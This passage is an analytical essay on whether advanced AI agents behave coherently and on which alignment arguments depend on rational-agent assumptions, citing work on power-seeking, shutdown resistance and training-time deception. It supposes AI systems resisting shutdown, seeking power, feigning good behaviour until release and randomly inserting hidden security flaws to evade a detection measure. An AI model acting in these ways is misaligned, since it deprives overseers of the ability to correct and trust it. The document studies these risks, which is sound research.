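Everyday observation suggests that intelligence and single-mindedness don't always go together. In a blog post, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He used coherence in a broader sense than satisfying the axioms. He asked judges how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

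Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, and did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 entities between them, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

One group of judges assessed intelligence and the other assessed coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. The judges also considered AI models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may have preserved greater intelligence only in animals that used it coherently enough to benefit.

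The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been ranking different things when they ranked coherence. A person with a job, three children and an interest in chess has no single obvious goal but may balance them well, so she would do badly on the first part of the question and better on the last. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that we may just understand less of what intelligent creatures are doing. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because its plans are harder to follow.

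Even if the rankings are right, they don't show that intelligent agents are safe. In the LessWrong discussion of the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter objected that the argument works only if an agent has to be more coherent than its victims to harm them. People are a counterexample, since they have driven many simpler animals to extinction. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this by suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% of it coherently would then have an effectiveness of 30, compared with 8 for an agent with a capability of 10 that uses 80% coherently.

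### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced the judges with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and asked whether they went wrong in the same way each time. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a value close to 1 means its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next with almost no consistent bias.

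For a multiple-choice question, an answer can be written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The error is then the squared distance from the correct list. If the correct answer is A, four models might score as follows:

| Answers over many attempts | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
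| A, B, C and D equally often | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is the most accurate, but its errors are the most incoherent. This is possible because the measure depends on the make-up of the errors, regardless of how common they are. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic version of the measure but found the same general pattern with this one.

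They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would want to avoid shutdown. For programming, they recorded which automatic checks a model's code passed. They normally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

Their most consistent finding was that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. On the science and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate. The arithmetic in the table, where fewer wrong answers raise the share, can't explain this because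 accuracy hardly differed.

The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. Accuracy improved on both the easy and the hardest questions.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. This result may depend on how the models were trained. They learned from the program's correct positions, but in the test they had to continue from wherever their previous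 step had left them. An agent that practised whole tasks would also practise recovering from its mistakes.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. If we averaged nine attempts by the model in the last row of the table, its variance would fall from 0.18 to 0.02, and its error-incoherence would fall from 90% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance fell in this way when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. But an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

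### The critics' case

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics replied that this prediction depends on a different kind of coherence from the consistency of a model's errors.

One objection is that the measure is a proportion of a model's error, so it can be high even when the model pursues the right answer very reliably. A model that gives the same wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts, and is right the rest of the time, has an error-incoherence of 99.9%. Conversely, a broken program that always answers "B" makes perfectly coherent errors but has no goal. Developers want AI agents that can complete long projects, and an agent that does this has to be coherent in the ordinary sense, even if its few remaining errors are incoherent.

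Critics also argue that errors on these tasks mostly show what a model can't do, while the worry about AI is that it will do something other than what people want. A model that doesn't know some chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time without any purpose in doing so. Harder tasks produce more slips, but there is no reason they should give a model more wrong goals. So the share of error from variance could rise with difficulty even if a wrong goal remained as strong as before.

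This second objection seems stronger. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks probably had no meaningful difference between what the training rewarded and what people intended. They add that such a difference, where it exists, could come to account for most of the error as models become more capable. Their experiments therefore mostly tested situations in which training was unlikely to have taught models to pursue the wrong thing.

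The measure could also miss deliberate misbehaviour. Suppose an agent adds a hidden security flaw to one in ten of the programs it writes, picking the programs at random to avoid detection. Its results would look like the last row of the table, and the measure would classify 90% of its error as incoherent, even though every flaw served the same purpose.

The researchers have since narrowed their claims. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", but the later version uses "error-incoherence". In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They defend measuring a proportion by saying they want to know what failures will look like, separately from how often they happen. This is useful to know when planning for failures, because running a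 task several times and comparing the results can catch scattered errors but not a mistake the model makes every time.

### Five measurements and a missing test

The five studies can all be right, because they measured different things:

| Study | What counts as coherent | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Choices in one format fit some utility function | Only one model tested |
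| *Utility Engineering* | Stated choices fit one scale, including choices between lotteries | More coherent |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Preferred outcomes lead to better work | No reliable effect in any of seven models |
| Sohl-Dickstein | People judge that behaviour serves consistent goals | Less coherent |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts go wrong in the same way | Mixed for model size, less coherent on longer tasks |

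Only the first two rows concern coherence in the sense of satisfying the axioms, and their evidence supports the prediction that more capable models are more coherent. That evidence comes mainly from models' stated preferences. None of the studies directly tested whether more capable models increasingly organise long stretches of work around a single goal of their own, and none shows that they do.

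A direct test would put obstacles in an agent's way. For example, experimenters could ask an agent to order parts for a factory 20 times, blocking a different supplier, website or method of payment each time. An agent with a goal should change its actions and still get the same result, whereas one that is only following a habit should get a different result when its usual route is blocked. The experimenters would also need to look for results that nobody requested. The agent might end 18 of the 20 attempts with extra access to the factory's accounts, obtained in several different ways. Its actions would look scattered even though the results were very consistent.

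The test should use the strongest available agents. The newest of the five studies, from June 2026, left out the frontier models then available, and the others used even older models. The test should also include tasks that take hours, because Hägele and colleagues found the clearest changes as tasks grew longer. An agent that pursues a goal for ten steps may no longer be pursuing it after a thousand.

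## Which alignment arguments depend on which parts of the model

Neither people nor today's AI systems come very close to maximising expected utility. Fears that advanced AI will gather power, resist shutdown or deceive its developers may still be justified, because some of the arguments for them would also apply to much less rational agents. Similarly, economists found in the 1960s that one of their central predictions did not depend on people being rational.

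### Buyers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that sales of a product fall when its price rises, even if buyers choose at random. Suppose a shopper spends $100 a month on coffee and tea, which both cost $2 a packet, and divides the money between them at random. On average she spends $50 on coffee and gets 25 packets. If the price of coffee doubles to $4, she still spends $50 on average but gets only 12.5 packets.

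In any month after the rise, she has a 25% chance of buying more coffee than in a given month before it. Across thousands of such shoppers, these differences average out and coffee sales halve.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the shopper doesn't have to pick every split with equal probability. The average quantity she buys is

average quantity = a·I / p

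where I is her budget, p is the price and a is the average share of the budget that goes on coffee. This falls as p rises, provided that a is above zero. It is also exactly what a rational shopper with a suitable utility function would buy, so nobody could tell the two apart from average sales.

In *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) explain that Becker's other irrational buyers repeat their last purchase. When coffee costs $4, nobody can afford more than 25 packets, so a habitual buyer who used to buy 40 has to cut back. In both cases the budget produces the result. The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in a blog post, *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), that it doesn't matter how the shoppers decide, or even whether they do anything we would call deciding.

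Becker took prices as given, and the economist Israel Kirzner objected that random buyers can't explain how prices reach the right level. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reply with a 1993 experiment in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let programs make random bids and offers in a market. When the programs had to stay within a budget, their prices came to resemble those of human traders after a few rounds.

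A false assumption about people matters only if the model's result depends on it, as Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) argue for economics in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*. A critic who points out that a model's agents are unrealistically rational also has to show that the result changes when the agents are less rational.

Becker's result also weakens a popular defence of rational-agent models, that a model is good enough if people behave as if it were true. Moscati and Tubaro reach this conclusion in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*. Falling coffee sales aren't evidence that shoppers are rational if shoppers who choose at random would produce the same fall. For the same reason, if AI agents start gathering resources, this alone won't show that they maximise expected utility.

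A budget limits a shopper whether or not she thinks about it, but a threat affects only someone who notices it. An article on the economics website Econlib gives the example of a mugger, whose threat would not deter a person acting at random. Similarly, an AI system won't try to stop people from shutting it down if it doesn't understand that they might. Arguments about how AI will respond to threats therefore depend on the AI being a more capable agent than Becker's shopper.

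### Seeking resources and power

Omohundro argued early on that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and his colleagues formalized it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. They proved that in certain environments, for most goals, the best policy keeps options open and so avoids shutdown.

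*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two, and a piece of fruit is best in the other four. If we know nothing about Pac-Man's goals and treat the six as equally likely, we should expect him to avoid the ghost two times out of three.

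Turner and Tadepalli found that the agent doesn't have to choose the best outcome. A program that picks one of the three outcomes at random and then brings it about also survives two times out of three. This is close to Becker's result, except that the program must be able to reach whatever outcome it picks. A driver who picks a destination at random won't get there by turning the wheel at random.

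Their example of a program without this ability is DQN, an early game-playing system that never learned to leave the first room of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. No change in the rewards could have made it collect treasure elsewhere, whereas a reward for a sword in another room could have drawn out a better explorer. This suggests that weak AI systems lack this tendency mainly because they are weak, and that inconsistent preferences would protect us much less.

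The result is not true by definition. Turner and his colleagues describe a case in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is more likely to be the best one.

However, the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most goals would now favour going to Dreamland. Similarly, if we split Pac-Man's death into ten deaths, 10 of the 12 outcomes are deaths, and counting suggests that he will usually choose the ghost. Surely no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, but this means that we have to know something about an agent's goals before we can count its outcomes.

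Thorstad also objects that training doesn't pick goals at random. A man who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he assigns to these actions would make him a criminal, but we can infer very little from this about how likely he is to commit a crime.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Turner does. He proves that in a single choice between any two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. When there are more than two, an agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In his example with three actions, the probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

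Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. If its desires for the prizes are random, the first is its favourite only one time in five, so it will probably wait. But the same bias can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. All else being equal, the bias makes it more likely to play.

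Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about. Access to extra lotteries never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off, because it can ignore them. For some goals the extra lotteries make it better off, and it may take a risk to get them.

In many real choices, though, each position offers something the other doesn't. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can then rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

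| Agent | Expected utility in the first position | Expected utility in the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy agent wants the power to avoid one disaster, and the hard one wants the power to get the one thing it likes. The problem largely disappears for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome would give both agents what they want. If AI agents have to compete with many strong rivals, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

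These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all find some tendency to keep options open, and Thorstad mainly disputes how far an agent would go. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

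To seek some power, an agent needs an aim it hasn't yet achieved, enough foresight to see that money or access would help, and the ability to get them. It doesn't need complete preferences, independence or unbounded utility. People violate the axioms and still pursue wealth and high office, so we can't expect inconsistency to stop AI from doing the same. But very few people try to rule the world, so human behavior supports the argument that AI would seek some power much better than the argument that it would cause a catastrophe by doing so. The second argument also requires an agent that cares too little about everything it would destroy.

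Some failures would weaken even the modest version. An agent subject to the hot stove effect might ask for more computing time, be refused and never ask again. Loss aversion would make an agent reluctant to risk what it already has. If extra options distort an agent's choices, as decoys distort people's, they can leave it worse off, so it has less reason to collect them.

### Resisting shutdown

An agent can't finish a task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. This argument assumes that the agent understands that shutdown is possible and prefers outcomes in which it keeps running. Elliott Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences so that they lack this preference, and has argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps.

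Suppose an agent translates documents, and its owner may switch it off at noon or let it run until evening. A natural design would make the agent indifferent between translating 10 documents by noon and 20 by evening. If it also prefers 21 documents by evening to 20, it must prefer 21 by evening to 10 by noon. So as soon as it expects to translate slightly more than 20 documents by evening, it has a reason to prevent the noon shutdown.

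Thornley's solution is a preferential gap. The agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. It prefers 21 documents by evening to 20, yet has no preference between either and 10 by noon. When it is uncertain how long it will run, it compares its options separately for each possible length. Suppose it could interfere with the off switch, at the cost of enough time to translate one document:

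| | Chance of shutdown at noon | Documents if shut down at noon | Documents if it runs until evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 50% | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Interferes with the switch | 10% | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of documents will interfere, but Thornley's agent will not, because interfering leaves it with one fewer document whether it stops at noon or in the evening.

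The argument for shutdown resistance thus depends on completeness in a way that the argument for power-seeking doesn't. This is also an unusual case in which developers might want an AI to depart from the expected-utility model. But the gap in the agent's preferences has to survive training. If developers reward the agent for its total output, it gets more reward by interfering with the switch than by leaving it alone, so training would remove the gap. The rule also gives the agent no reason to leave the switch alone if it gives up nothing by interfering.

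Other failures have mixed effects. If an agent's choices depend on wording, it may accept shutdown in one conversation and resist in another, so its resistance is harder to predict and passing a safety test is weaker evidence that it is safe. An agent with no long-term goal could also resist shutdown because it imitates human text. Human writing includes many characters who beg for their lives, and a model could act like one of them without working out what it would lose by being shut down.

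### Feigning good behaviour in training

Suppose training gives an AI system a goal that its developers didn't intend. If it pursues the goal openly, they will probably correct it. It could instead behave well until they release it and then pursue its own goal.

This argument requires much more planning than the first two. The system has to know that it is in training, expect its goal to last until release and care enough about what happens then. Suppose that misbehaving now is worth 1 to the system, misbehaving after release is worth 10, and release is 100 steps away. If the system discounts the future by 1% per step, the later opportunity is worth about 3.7 now, so the system does better by waiting. At 3% per step, the later opportunity is worth less than 0.5, so the system does better by misbehaving now. A system with reversing impatience could also plan to wait and then give in when a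 tempting opportunity comes up during training.

It is less obvious that a system would protect its goal at all, though Gallow's results give the idea some support. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping its desires gives it whichever of two outcomes it now values more, and changing them gives it a third outcome. If its values for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

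Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Their argument shows at most that changing goals isn't irrational. A system that wants a certain result next year can still see that retraining it this year would make that result less likely, and this is enough for it to feign good behaviour.

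Inconsistency is a bigger obstacle. A system that shows its real goal in only 1% of tests has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without showing it. Developers might mistake such a slip for an ordinary error, especially if most of a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, as Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks. But a pretence that depends on the order of two options or the wording of a question won't last long.

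The system does not need complete preferences or independence to keep up a deception. A person can violate both and still keep up a lie for years if she has one firm aim and can remember her story. An AI system may not have to remember its story, since copies with the same weights could work out the same plan each time, but they would have to do so in thousands of different conversations.

### Pursuing one goal to extremes

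Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test drugs faster. The system has a goal that most people share but gives no weight to anything else.

Expected-utility theory doesn't imply this kind of single-mindedness. The argument also needs a goal that outweighs all the others, and it is strongest when getting more of that goal never stops mattering. Suppose an agent has 100 paperclips, values every additional one equally, and can repeatedly bet them all on a 51% chance of doubling them. Every bet raises its expected number of paperclips by 2%, so it keeps betting. After ten bets, it has a 99.9% chance of having none.

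If the agent's utility for x paperclips is x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1, it should refuse the first bet, because keeping 100 paperclips has a utility of 0.5 and the bet has an expected utility of 0.34. An agent might also refuse because it gives extra weight to certainty, which violates independence.

Bounded utility isn't enough to make an agent safe. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips could keep building cameras to check that it has 100, because each camera makes it slightly more certain. It will stop only if it cares about the time and resources the cameras take or is content with being nearly sure. People usually stop for both reasons, since they have other things to do and often satisfice.

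Thorstad thinks that language models understand human instructions too well to make the mistake Russell describes. When he gave GPT-4o the cancer example, it refused to infect anyone and explained why. This counts against the idea that an AI would take every instruction literally, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do. Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferences models state can have no effect on how hard they work, and a model's stated moral objections may likewise have no effect on its actions.

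The preferences that models stated in *Utility Engineering* didn't look single-minded. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and it remains unclear whether those agents were pursuing their own goals or just persisting too hard with their tasks. An agent that persists too hard could do serious harm even if it has no utility function and no aim beyond its current task.

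### Predicting an AI by solving for its best action

The most ambitious use of the model is to write down an AI system's goal, calculate the action that best achieves it and predict that the system will take that action. This requires nearly all of the model's assumptions. The system's preferences have to be complete, transitive, stable over time and unaffected by wording. They also have to satisfy independence, or the calculation will give wrong predictions about choices involving risk. Both the system and whoever is making the prediction must have enough computation to find the best action.

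Even then, the prediction is only as good as our knowledge of the system's goals and beliefs. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski discuss a well-known failure of this kind in political science, William Niskanen's 1970s model, which explained the growth of government by assuming that officials try to maximise their budgets. But the easiest way for a manager to earn more may be a promotion to another department, and she may have to cut her present budget to get it. Assuming she maximises utility doesn't help us predict her decision until we know what she wants and how she can get it.

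Small errors also add up. If the model correctly predicts 90% of an agent's decisions and its errors are independent, it has only a 12% chance of predicting 20 decisions in a row. This matters less if we only want to know roughly where the agent will end up. An observer who can't predict any single purchase by a trading agent might still be right that it won't spend more than it has, for the same reason that Becker was right about coffee.

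The best reasoning models come close to what this argument requires in simple gambles like those of Ge and colleagues. This does not show that they would come close in a month-long project, where the best plan is too hard to compute and the agent's goal is uncertain.

### The arguments set against the failures

The table gives rough judgements of how much each failure would weaken each argument if AI systems had it:

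| Argument | Reversing impatience | Choices change with wording | Shortcuts on long plans | Gaps in preferences | Violations of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will seek resources and power | a little | a little | some | a little | a little |
| AI will resist shutdown | some | some | some | a lot | a little |
| AI will feign good behaviour in training | a lot | a lot | a lot | a little | a little |
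| AI will pursue one goal to extremes | some | some | some | some | some |
| We can predict AI by solving for its best action | a lot | a lot | a lot | a lot | a lot |

Violations of independence, which economists have studied since Allais, make little difference to the first three arguments. An agent can give too much weight to certainty and still want power, avoid shutdown and lie. Failures such as losing patience, or answering differently when a question is reworded, would do the most to prevent deception.

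The failures also differ in how long they are likely to last. Developers are working hard to make agents better at long plans, so any safety that comes from poor planning is probably temporary. A preferential gap about shutdown could last longer, because developers would have built it in on purpose and could test for it.

### An illustrative estimate

Assigning probabilities to an argument's premises shows how much a failure of the agent model matters to the argument. Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could disempower humanity has six premises. The first is that powerful AI agents will be feasible by 2070, and the last is that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. The same method works for the argument about feigned behaviour.

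The probabilities below are invented for illustration. They concern one failure, reversing impatience, in a single future model, and each is the probability given that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | If the failure doesn't carry over | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives the model a strong goal that its developers didn't intend | 30% | 30% |
| The model understands that it is in training and that developers would correct it | 80% | 80% |
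| The goal lasts, and the model is patient enough to wait for release | 50% | 20% |
| The model keeps up the pretence without detection | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 6% | 2.4% |

We don't know which column applies. A model that can't tell when its developers will release it might abandon its plan out of uncertainty, but it may have nothing like temptation. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the failure carries over to AI should put the overall probability at 0.6·2.4% + 0.4·6%, or about 3.8%. If experiments then showed that models reliably stick to plans that involve waiting, she might lower the 60% to 20%, which would raise her estimate to 5.3%.

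Suppose that sensitivity to wording would also reduce the probability of the last condition from 50% to 20%, and that this failure too has a 60% chance of carrying over. If the two failures are independent, the estimate falls to about 2.5%. If the same improvement in training would remove both, so that a model has either both failures or neither, the estimate is 3.0%. Treating failures with a common cause as independent safeguards therefore understates the risk.

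Impatience that makes an agent reverse its preferences would matter much less to the argument about power, because money and access help with tomorrow's goals as well as next year's. If it lowered the probability of one condition in that argument from 80% to 70%, the final estimate would fall by only an eighth, whatever the probabilities of the other conditions.
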